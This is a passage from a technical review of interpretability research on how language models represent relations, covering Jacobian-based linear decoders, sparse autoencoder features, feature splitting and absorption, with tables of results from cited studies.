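1. Collect reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries, and compute the Jacobian at each of them with the neutral prompt.
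2. Take the difference between the hidden state for France and the hidden state for each reference subject, multiply it by that subject's Jacobian, and average the results. This brings out what distinguishes France from the other countries.
3. Convert the result into a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Find the position of the model's own answer to the relation, such as "Paris".

The median position was about 7 for capitals and about 5,000 for fathers. The 0.74 correlation mentioned earlier uses these positions and covers the 28 relations with named subjects. The correlation remained when the researchers left out each type of subject in turn, and when they controlled for the frequency of the answers.

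To check that the lens measures how prominently a subject's vector encodes an answer, the researchers had the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often the correct object appeared. Objects that appeared more often in the text also ranked more often among the lens's top five tokens, with a correlation of 0.57 over 14 relations.

The prediction still depends partly on the relation. The lens uses no information about the relation, but the score depends on where the relation's answers rank. For the same countries, faithfulness was 1.00 for language, 0.88 for capital and 0.40 for currency, so it doesn't depend on the subject alone. It seems to depend on how strongly the subject's vector indicates the particular answer.

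Some decoders do better than the lens predicts because there are few possible answers. The continent of a landmark had a median position of about 270, yet the decoder agreed with the model 92% of the time. With five continents to choose from, the decoder needs only weak information to match the model's answer. Decoders for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where almost every subject has a different answer, did worse than predicted.

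Scoring only the first token causes another problem. When the model was prompted for where someone studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and this counts as a complete answer. A decoder that ignored the person and always gave "University" would therefore have scored 59%, exactly the faithfulness of the decoder for universities. Similarly, about 60% of the fathers and mothers in the dataset share a first token with someone else in the same list.

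The lens predicts individual facts less well. Within a relation, its ranking of the right answer should correlate with the decoder's, but the median correlation was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to faults in the data. Besides the weak first tokens, some names point to the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better. These faults are real, but the low correlations could also mean that the lens captures a difference between kinds of relation rather than what makes a particular fact decodable.

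The correlation also varies between models. It was between 0.43 and 0.69 in the six others tested, and lowest in GPT-J, the model used in most of the work on these decoders. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. In that model, reading tokens directly from the subject's hidden state, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better than the lens did, with a correlation of 0.79. This still supports the idea that the subject's vector matters, but not the particular way the lens measures it.

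### Wording, layers and training frequency

A poor decoder doesn't show that the information is missing or encoded non-linearly, since a different linear method may find it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compares the Jacobian decoder with a linear probe trained on thousands of sentences. From the hidden state for a sentence without a question, the probe predicts the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of answers when asked a question about that sentence. The four questions concern the sentence's language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. In this report's terms, these are attributes of a sentence, so the study is more relevant to linear readout than to relations between words.

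In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe matched the model's own answers with an F1 of 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.88 for opinion and 0.94 for truth. The Jacobian decoder came close only on truth. Its failure on language and tense is therefore due more to the Jacobian approximation than to the model. The same can't be assumed for fathers or CEOs, because a probe needs many examples of each answer, and most fathers in the dataset appear only once.

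Measuring a decoder's faithfulness only by the model's answers can hide a bias that the decoder has copied from the model. Valer and colleagues report F1 against both the model's answers and the true labels, which reveals one such case. With the prompt that the Jacobian decoder requires, Gemma 2 2B tended to call sentences "Arabic" or "Swahili" whatever their language. The decoder reproduced this bias, so it matched the model fairly well but was almost never right.

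A decoder that fails at one layer may work at another, and the choice of layer matters more for some questions than for others. In Llama, the probe already worked well for language and tense in the early layers, but it worked best for truth and opinion in the middle layers. Hernandez and colleagues found that the decoder for an athlete's sport worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then failed abruptly. When they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the name, the decoder kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that late layers discard facts about the subject to make room for the information the model needs to predict the next word.

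The wording of the question had a smaller effect. For capitals, Hernandez and colleagues tried four phrasings in GPT-J, and faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. Valer and colleagues asked Llama, in four languages, which language a sentence was written in, and the probe's scores ranged from 0.90 in Italian to 0.98 in English. Gemma's scores varied more, from 0.51 to 0.65. These experiments show that linear readout still works after rewording if researchers fit a new map to each version, but not that a map fitted to one wording works for another. That would be stronger evidence that the map had isolated the relation.

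Training data may explain why linear decoders for relations of the same logical form differ so much in faithfulness. Countries have one capital and companies usually have one CEO, yet in GPT-J the faithfulness scores were 0.88 for capitals and 0.06 for CEOs. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) find that decoders are more faithful when subjects and objects frequently occur together in the training data.

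Rohweder and colleagues checked this against OLMo's public training data. Across the 28 relations, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both subject and object, 0.57 with the number that mention the object at all, and only 0.14 with the number that mention the subject. These correlations are exploratory and come from a small set of overlapping relations, so their order may not hold elsewhere.

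The same pattern appears within a single relation. Of the 22 countries in the swapping test, nine came from the original dataset and 13 were additions that appear less often in text. The decoder named the capital for seven of the nine but only five of the 13, although the model itself could name them all. Some of the decoder's errors were cities with a strong connection to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. Others repeated the country's name.

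## Does a sparse autoencoder give a relation its own feature?

Researchers fit a linear relation decoder to examples of a relation they have chosen. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on hidden states, so it will learn a feature for a relation only if that feature lowers its training loss.

### What the training rewards

The loss given earlier, ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖f‖₁, depends only on reconstruction error and total activation. A feature for "capital of" lowers the loss if it helps rebuild hidden states with little activation, but a feature for one frequent combination may lower it more.

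Suppose a model represents "capital" by a unit vector c and "France" by a perpendicular unit vector r, and the hidden state for text about the capital of France is c + r. An autoencoder could reconstruct this state in two ways.

| Features used | Activations | Penalty ‖f‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" and "France" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| "capital of France" | √2 | 1.41 |

The combined feature has the direction (c + r)/√2. Both reconstructions are exact, so the losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the combined feature. The variant that keeps only the K largest activations creates a similar incentive, because the combined feature uses one of the K places instead of two.

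But a feature for the capital of France doesn't help represent the capital of Japan. Representing 10 relations and 200 countries would take 210 features if each relation and each country had its own, but 2,000 if each combination did. If the dictionary (the autoencoder's full set of features) is limited in size, combined features should therefore be useful mainly for frequent combinations.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this on a tiny network whose true features are known. The data have two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. Each input contains one feature from each set, and all four combinations are equally common. The network compresses the four features into two dimensions, and the autoencoders have to recover the features from those two dimensions.

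When the two features in an input always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned the combinations, which are arguably the natural units of such data. But when the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more consistently, over a hundredfold range of learning rates and penalties. The penalty helps explain this, because it is 1.5 when separate features represent an input with strengths 1 and 0.5, but only 1.41 when the combined directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 reconstruct the same input exactly.

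An input that contains only one feature incurs a penalty of 1 if the autoencoder learns separate features and 1.41 if it learns combined ones, so such inputs should favour separate features. But some autoencoders learned combined features even when these inputs made up 75% of the data.

This toy model is a special case because it has as many combinations as features. Two sets of n features have 2n features in total but n² combinations, and the researchers expect autoencoders to learn the separate features when n is large.

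*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more general argument for separation. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by using the single word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to add another invented word, "nosidewalk", and would lose that saving.

The theory assumes that every representation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large fixed set. Under this assumption, larger autoencoders provably recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The proof requires that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, and that the autoencoder allows the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. If "capital" and "France" are atoms, each should get its own feature once the autoencoder is large enough.

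### Feature splitting

A general feature can also disappear as the dictionary grows. Take a representation with atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and suppose every text about pets is about a dog or a cat. What the autoencoder learns depends on how many features it has available for pets:

- With one feature, it learns mostly the "pet" direction, and the feature is active on all the texts about pets.
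- With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature is active on all of them any longer.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

Researchers use the term "feature splitting" for the step from one feature to two. The atomic theory predicts the step to three, and Peng and colleagues looked for it in autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on vectors from two text-embedding models. In one example, the inputs start with the letter "a". The table shows how often the autoencoder's "a" feature was active on inputs with three of the possible two-letter beginnings.

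| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At the middle size, more specific features were active instead on most of these inputs. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest ones, so the limit on active features seems to matter more here than dictionary size.

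If an autoencoder has no feature for "capital of", the model may still have a direction for that relation. The autoencoder may have divided it among features for European capitals, Asian capitals and so on, and a different setting might bring the general feature back. This is an extrapolation from experiments on spelling, geography and biological species, which used one vector per text instead of a language model's hidden states.

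### One concept in several roles

Splitting divides a concept by topic. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how an autoencoder might also divide it by role. They start from the difference between a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. If the model simply added the two animals' vectors, both scenes would have the same representation. One way to keep them apart is to transform one of the vectors with a matrix A before adding it:

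z = x + Ay

Here x is the animal on top and y is the one underneath. For example, let duck = (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara = (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A move the first two numbers into the last two places. The duck on the capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and the capybara on the duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

An autoencoder trained on many such scenes would probably learn one feature for each coordinate: duck on top, capybara on top, duck underneath and capybara underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. With m concepts in two roles, there would be 2m features, none of which stands for "perched on". The relation is in the matrix A, which links each animal's two features, and the autoencoder doesn't output A.

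Other ways of combining concepts would make relations even harder to find. If the model multiplied two concepts' vectors instead of adding them, each pair could have its own direction, so m concepts would give m² possible features. An autoencoder might find "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare.

A model could also mark related words with a shared label. In "a red square and a blue circle", "red" and "square" would share one label, and "blue" and "circle" another. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence that some language models do something like this. An autoencoder learns directions that recur across texts, so it might not find these labels, which could be different in every text.

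The two researchers call these arguments conjectural, and the arguments rest on idealised cases. As a possible sign of the problem, they cite Bricken and colleagues, who found separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in writing about poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. Ordinary feature splitting could produce the same result.

As a better test, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates. They also suggest training autoencoders on the differences between two tokens' vectors, where a relation might show up as a feature. They warn that if a concept has several features, the model may use each differently, so the feature that best detects the concept may not be the best one for changing the output.

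### Features for values and features for operations

The most direct evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two roles a feature can have. A value-like feature corresponds to a piece of information, such as Paris, whatever the prompt is about. A pointer-like feature corresponds to an operation, such as copying, that applies to whatever words the prompt supplies. A feature for a relation such as country to capital would be pointer-like, since it would have to work for every country.

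They studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each. The autoencoders, called ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK, limit activity in different ways. Four of the five tasks depend on the prompt:

- In the copying task, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- In the label task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of random words, and the model must find the label for the set it is shown.
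- In the rule task, the prompt links invented categories, and the model must complete sentences such as "Every storpist is a", where the answer is "stopin".
- In the translation task, the prompt sets the language but the model has to know the word, so the task is a mixture of the two roles.

The fifth task uses RAVEL's cities and countries, which the model has to have learned in training. The table shows how many features Hoang and colleagues selected for each task.

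| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Label | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Rule | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| City to country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because the selection rules were different. For the prompt tasks, a feature had to be active on at least 90% of the examples and about equally reliable across 1,000 prompt designs. For cities, the researchers trained a mask to choose features that could be swapped between two cities to change the country without affecting other attributes.

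A swap from Tokyo to Paris has to transfer the specific country, Japan, so the city-to-country sets need features for many countries. These features probably represent the values of an attribute, not the relation between a city and its country. The sets therefore don't show that one relation takes up thousands of features.

The small sets for the prompt tasks look more like features for a relation, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy. Hoang and colleagues tested this on examples that the model had answered correctly. Removing the nine TopK features for the label task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, though for copying with the ReLU autoencoder accuracy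 fell by only 4.3 points.

This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but not that each task has its own features. In the TopK autoencoder, the reported overlap implies that four of the five copying features were also among the nine label-task features. Those four may support a general ability to find things in the prompt. None of the features for the prompt tasks was in the city-to-country sets, but the selection rules were so different that this is only weak evidence that the model keeps the two kinds of task separate.

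### What happens when one feature is removed?

A feature adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, so one might expect its removal to change the output in a fixed way too. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active. Each time they recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens:

Δ = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

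The researchers computed both sets of scores from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects of the feature. They then compared the directions of the changes in the scores. If the average cosine between the changes is close to 1, removing the feature changes the scores in nearly the same direction everywhere. If not, the changes might still be confined to a few directions, or they might be spread across many.

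The results for the city-to-country features were:

| Features | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least eight usable contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Effects organised along a few directions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Effects in one consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |

So a consistent direction is rare even for features tied to facts. It is also rare for the prompt tasks, which had 239 selected features, counting a feature once for each task that selected it. Three had one consistent direction, three had effects within a few directions, 74 were diffuse, and 159 didn't fit any of the categories. The exact shares are uncertain because so many features were unclassified, but features with effects within a few directions make up about 1% of the prompt-task selections, compared with 14 to 36% of the city features in the table.

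These results count against steering a model by adding one feature's direction and expecting the same effect in every prompt, but not against the existence of relation features. A feature for "capital of" should raise the score of "Paris" when the subject is France and of "Tokyo" when it is Japan, so its effects should vary between prompts. But the effects of a feature with no coherent role would also vary. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether removing the feature lowers the right answer's score each time without changing the answers for other relations.

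The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary size. It may also understate how general some features are, because it measures only their effect on the next token.

### Do good scores show that the features are real?

These experiments assume that an autoencoder's features correspond to something in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether the usual tests can show this. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

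When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features; one found only three of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare relation could therefore lack its own feature even in an autoencoder that reconstructs the data well.

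The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones. In one version, the directions that the features add stay fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's directions, which determine when each feature is active, stay fixed instead. In a third, the added directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table compares this third version with normal training on Gemma-2-2B.

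| Test | Normal training | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute in RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, this leaves a lot of room for learning, and the encoder also trains freely. The two versions with fixed random parts came close to normal training only at predicting a concept from a single feature. They did clearly worse at reconstruction (0.58 and 0.60) and at changing one attribute (about 0.6).

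That last result matters most for claims about relation features. Among more than 70,000 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Someone who finds a feature that is active mostly on antonyms should check how good a match the same search finds in a randomised autoencoder. Diera and Scherp's control used random features from the same autoencoder, so it doesn't test this. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

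*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* gives a more favourable picture. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. The study takes texts or words with known labels, such as news topics or parts of speech, and compares how a unit's activations are distributed under each of the k labels:

separability = √( (H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

Here fᵢ is the distribution of activations for label i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are the same for every label and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows the average score in Gemma-2-2B for the model's neurons (the individual numbers in its hidden state) and for an autoencoder with about 65,000 features.

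| Labels | Model's neurons | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The better separation also helped the method described earlier, which suppresses a unit most strongly at values distinctive of the target concept. That method was more selective on autoencoder features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting units to zero was more selective on the features in only 19 of 40.

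These results don't conflict with those of Korznikov and colleagues, because the comparison is with ordinary neurons, not with a randomised autoencoder. Some of the gain may come from sparsity alone. A unit scores 1 if all its activations fall under one label, and this could happen by chance if the unit is rarely active. The labels also describe single words or texts, so a high score doesn't show that any feature separates synonyms from antonyms.

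Features that recur across separately trained autoencoders are better evidence that training finds something real. Earlier work found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features. But Peng and colleagues report that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary they trained. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Fixed random directions wouldn't produce such matches, because in thousands of dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other.

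The atomic theory also fits the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where the autoencoders found the most common features first. But Peng and colleagues expect the rarer features to appear as the dictionary grows, provided the number of active features is right. In the artificial test, three of the four autoencoder designs missed most features even when the dictionary size and the number of active features were both correct.

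Even a complete list of atoms might not include relations. If a model represents the duck on top and the duck underneath with different directions, as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest it might, they would be two separate atoms under the atomic theory. An autoencoder could then recover both correctly and still have no feature for "perched on".

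## Can a relation be read from how sparse features stand to one another?

If an autoencoder has one feature for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath, the relation "perched on" might still show up in how such features are arranged. Their directions are the easiest thing to compare. Researchers can compute the cosine similarity of any two features or place all of them on a two-dimensional map. Bricken and colleagues drew such a map and found clusters of related features.

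But features have the same problem as word vectors. The cosine between a "hot" feature and a "cold" feature is also a single symmetric number, and a two-dimensional map preserves even less information than the cosines. At a coarse scale, closeness between features tracks subject matter. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 features of Gemma-2-2b by which ones were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens, without using their directions. A simple classifier could then predict a feature's group from its direction much better than from random directions. When they made only two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. Two features in the code group can still be related in many different ways.

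### Equal offsets and opposite directions

The word-offset method assumes that one direction leads from every country to its capital. Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern among sparse features. For four features such as a = Austria, b = Vienna, c = Switzerland and d = Bern, they wanted

b − a ≈ d − c

or, in a looser version, two offsets that are parallel but differ in length. They computed the offset between every pair of features and grouped similar offsets together, expecting one group per relation.

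This first search found mostly noise. To find out why, they turned to the model's own hidden states for word pairs already known to share a relation. Even there the offsets often failed to match, and the cause they identified was what they call distractors, properties that have nothing to do with the relation. One of these was word length. An invented example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate be the number of letters in the word, and let the second be 5 for capitals and 0 for countries:

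Austria = (7, 0), Vienna = (6, 5), Switzerland = (11, 0), Bern = (4, 5)

The two offsets are (−1, 5) and (−7, 5), with a cosine of only 0.73. Without the first coordinate they are identical.

The search is another likely source of noise. About 16,000 features form roughly 128 million pairs, so some offsets will match by accident. Offsets that start from the same feature also resemble each other, whatever the features represent. For example, if three features have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the offsets from the first to the other two have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

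Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to remove the distractors. Given offsets grouped by relation, this method keeps the directions along which the groups differ and discards those along which offsets vary within a group, such as word length. In their plots, the groups became much tighter, and the Austria and Switzerland offsets became much closer to parallel.

This helps less than it seems to, because the method must be given pairs that share a relation and so can't discover one. It is also designed to tighten whatever groups it is given, and it can do this for almost any grouping if there are fewer word pairs than the 2,304 numbers in a hidden state. Testing it on offsets left out of the fitting would be fairer. The improvement is in hidden states, although the paper's summary attributes the pattern to sparse features. Even perfectly parallel offsets might only separate countries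 as a group from capitals as a group, the problem that Fournier and colleagues found in word vectors.

A simpler test is whether features for antonyms point in opposite directions. A small experiment on two layers of Gemma-2-2b compared 20 pairs of features with opposite descriptions, such as "happy" and "sad", with randomly chosen pairs. The average cosine similarity was about the same in both groups. Features that pointed in nearly opposite directions usually had unrelated meanings. For example, a feature for sports injuries and one for celestial bodies had a cosine similarity of −0.96. In the same experiment, adding the "sad" feature while the model answered "How are you?" made 8 of 20 replies sad, but subtracting the "happy" feature made only 2 sad.

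So reversing a feature doesn't give its opposite, but the vectors might still encode opposition. If "hot" were (1, 1) and "cold" (1, −1), with the same two coordinates as in the earlier invented example, the shared part would cancel the opposed part and their cosine would be 0, the same as for two unrelated features. The experiment also relied on automatically written descriptions of the features, which may be wrong.

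### Features that are active together

Instead of comparing directions, researchers can count how often two features are active on the same text. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for text embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. They wanted to find "feature families", each with a general parent and several more specific children. After setting aside features that were hard to interpret, they built the families as follows:

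1. For each pair of features, count the abstracts on which both are active and divide by the number on which the first is active. Ignore values below 0.1.
2. Join the features into a tree, using the strongest links that don't create a loop.
3. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one.
4. Treat a feature at the top of the tree, with everything below it, as a family. Then remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller families.

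The table shows how much more often child features occurred with their parent than with each other. It also shows how many features belonged to a family that a language model could describe well enough to predict the family's activity.

| Abstracts | Features in the autoencoder | Parent-child to child-child ratio | Share of features in a clear family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 11.0 | 0.36 |
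| Astronomy | 6,144 | 11.8 | 0.31 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 6.9 | 0.24 |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 1.2 | 0.41 |

A high ratio is consistent with a hierarchy, in which siblings share a parent but rarely appear together. It can also arise without one, because step 3 always makes the more frequent feature the parent. If a parent were active on 10% of abstracts and each child on 1%, the ratio would be 10 even if all the features were independent. The ratios for machine learning are low in any case.

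Frequency also determines the direction of every link, but it is a weak guide to which concept is broader. Suppose a "rain" feature is active on 1,000 texts and an "umbrella" feature on 200, with 180 texts in common. The rain feature is then active on 90% of the umbrella texts, and the umbrella feature on 18% of the rain texts, so the link runs from rain to umbrella. An umbrella isn't a kind of rain, but "animal" and "dog" could produce the same counts. So could a whole and one of its parts, or two words from a stock phrase.

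Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, instead divided the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. For rain and umbrella this gives 180/1,020, or 0.18. The measure is symmetric, like cosine, and they chose it partly to give less weight to pairs in which one feature is active on every token where the other is. A broader term and a narrower one should produce this pattern, so the measure tends to miss the relation that O'Neill and colleagues were looking for.

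It found other kinds of group, such as months of the year. In Gemma-2-2b, one group was active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature was active in every case, and others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". Intermediate phrases activated a mix of these features: the "some of" feature was stronger than the "all of" feature for "many of", but weaker for "almost all of". The features therefore jointly represented a position on a scale of quantity, which no single feature did.

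This result is more specific than a shared topic, but Clarke and colleagues found it by searching groups of five to seven features for ones they could interpret. Groups also became smaller and less common as the dictionary grew, so some of these connections may come from a small autoencoder's coarse features rather than from the model.

The result also depends on the length of text over which co-activation is counted. A paragraph about the weather may activate features for both "hot" and "cold", but a single word rarely will. Counting by abstract or paragraph would therefore make opposites look closely connected, while counting by token would make them look mutually exclusive.

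### Features that divide up one curve

Some features do not activate together because they belong to the same concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for such a concept lie along a curved shape, which they call a manifold. The days, for example, form a ring. When the researchers moved a hidden state gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

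A ring fits in a plane, so an autoencoder could reconstruct it with a few features that are active for every day. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs, and these used more features. Many of the features covered only a stretch of the curve, which the researchers call tiling. With calendar years, some features responded to the decade, and others responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years.

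Cosine similarity is a poor way to find such a group. Suppose the features for the seven days point from the centre of a ring to seven evenly spaced positions on it. The cosine of Monday with Tuesday is 0.62, with Wednesday −0.22 and with Thursday −0.90, so Monday and Thursday look like opposites. Comparing offsets fails too, because the offset from Monday to Tuesday and the offset from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of −0.90. "The day after" is the same rotation everywhere on the ring, but a search for equal offsets would miss it.

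Bhalla and colleagues therefore used a model from physics, the Ising model. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each combination of active features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features that tile a curve should have strong negative couplings, so the method treats strong couplings of either sign as a reason to group features.

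The researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given the other, separated the three sets most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions didn't separate them. The test was small and the researchers had used labels to select the features, but the couplings also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. They also revealed an unexpected group for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing.

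A coupling still doesn't show which relation holds between two features. "Monday" and "Tuesday" would have a negative coupling because they are successive days, "hot" and "cold" because they are ends of a scale, and "robin" and "sparrow" because they are two kinds of bird. To tell these relations apart, someone has to inspect the shape that the features cover. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that features with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

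### Conditions for a broader-narrower relation

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues set out requirements for a broader-narrower relation between features. First, each feature must stand for a recognisable concept, which they measure by how similar the pictures that activate it are. Links between a parent such as "tennis" and a child such as "tennis racket" or "tennis serve" must meet six further conditions.

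| Condition | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The child is more specific | Whether the child's pictures resemble each other more than the parent's do |
| Children of one parent are similar | Average cosine between the typical pictures of each child |
| The parent is active whenever the child is | Share of the child's pictures on which the parent is active |
| The parent is at least as strong | Share of pictures with both active on which the parent is stronger |
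| The parent often has an active child | Share of the parent's pictures with at least one active child |
| Their strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

These conditions are stricter than a count of shared texts, and three of them depend on direction. The researchers tested the first condition's measure on the hand-built hierarchy of picture categories in ImageNet, a large image collection. The measure scored the narrower category as more specific in 94% of the links.

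The same measure would still accept rain and umbrella if pictures of umbrellas are more alike than pictures of rain. The researchers partly intend this breadth. Their definition covers cases such as tennis as a kind of sport and a racket as one aspect of tennis. A racket isn't a kind of tennis, so even a perfect score wouldn't distinguish the hypernyms in the earlier experiments from other links between general and specific things.

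### How absorption hides the parent

A true pair can also fail these conditions because the autoencoder limits how much its features activate. Every picture of a tennis racket is also a picture about tennis, so the "tennis racket" feature can include the "tennis" direction in its own direction. The "tennis" feature can then stay inactive when a racket appears. David Chanin and colleagues studied this effect, called feature absorption, in 2024. A feature that seems to mean "tennis" will therefore miss many obvious pictures of tennis, even though the network's representation of those pictures still contains tennis.

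The amount of absorption can vary. Let t be the direction for tennis and r a perpendicular direction for what a racket adds, both of length 1. A picture has the representation t + ar, where a measures how prominent the racket is. Suppose the racket feature has absorbed half of t, so that its direction is r + 0.5t before rescaling. The autoencoder can reconstruct the picture exactly as

t + ar = a(r + 0.5t) + (1 − 0.5a)t

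The "tennis" activation is now 1 − 0.5a, so it shrinks as the racket becomes more prominent:

| Prominence of the racket (a) | "Tennis" activation without absorption | "Tennis" activation with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Once the racket direction is rescaled to length 1, the total activation is about 1 + 0.6a instead of 1 + a, which is why a sparsity penalty favours absorption. In the last row the parent is inactive, which Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption. In the rows above it, both features are active but the stronger child weakens the parent, which they call soft absorption. Their conditions on strength are meant to detect soft absorption, which a test that records only whether features are active would miss.

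### Scores for six kinds of autoencoder

Grandien and colleagues tested six autoencoder designs on representations from CLIP, an image network that learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. Each autoencoder had about 6,144 features. Only one design, H-SAE, has built-in links between parent and child features. For the others, they used 500,000 pictures to find pairs in which the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, and they evaluated the links on another 500,000.

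This rule largely guarantees the third condition. It also excludes most pairs with hard absorption before scoring, so the scores cover only the remaining links. The table shows average counts for CLIP over three training runs, along with the researchers' main findings.

| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper | How the links scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, the standard design | 2,120 | 80 | Good on specificity and sibling similarity, poor on the strength conditions; parents seldom have an active child |
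| EWG-SAE, separate groups with different sparsity | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK and often slightly worse |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | Better than TopK on activity overall, but near chance on specificity |
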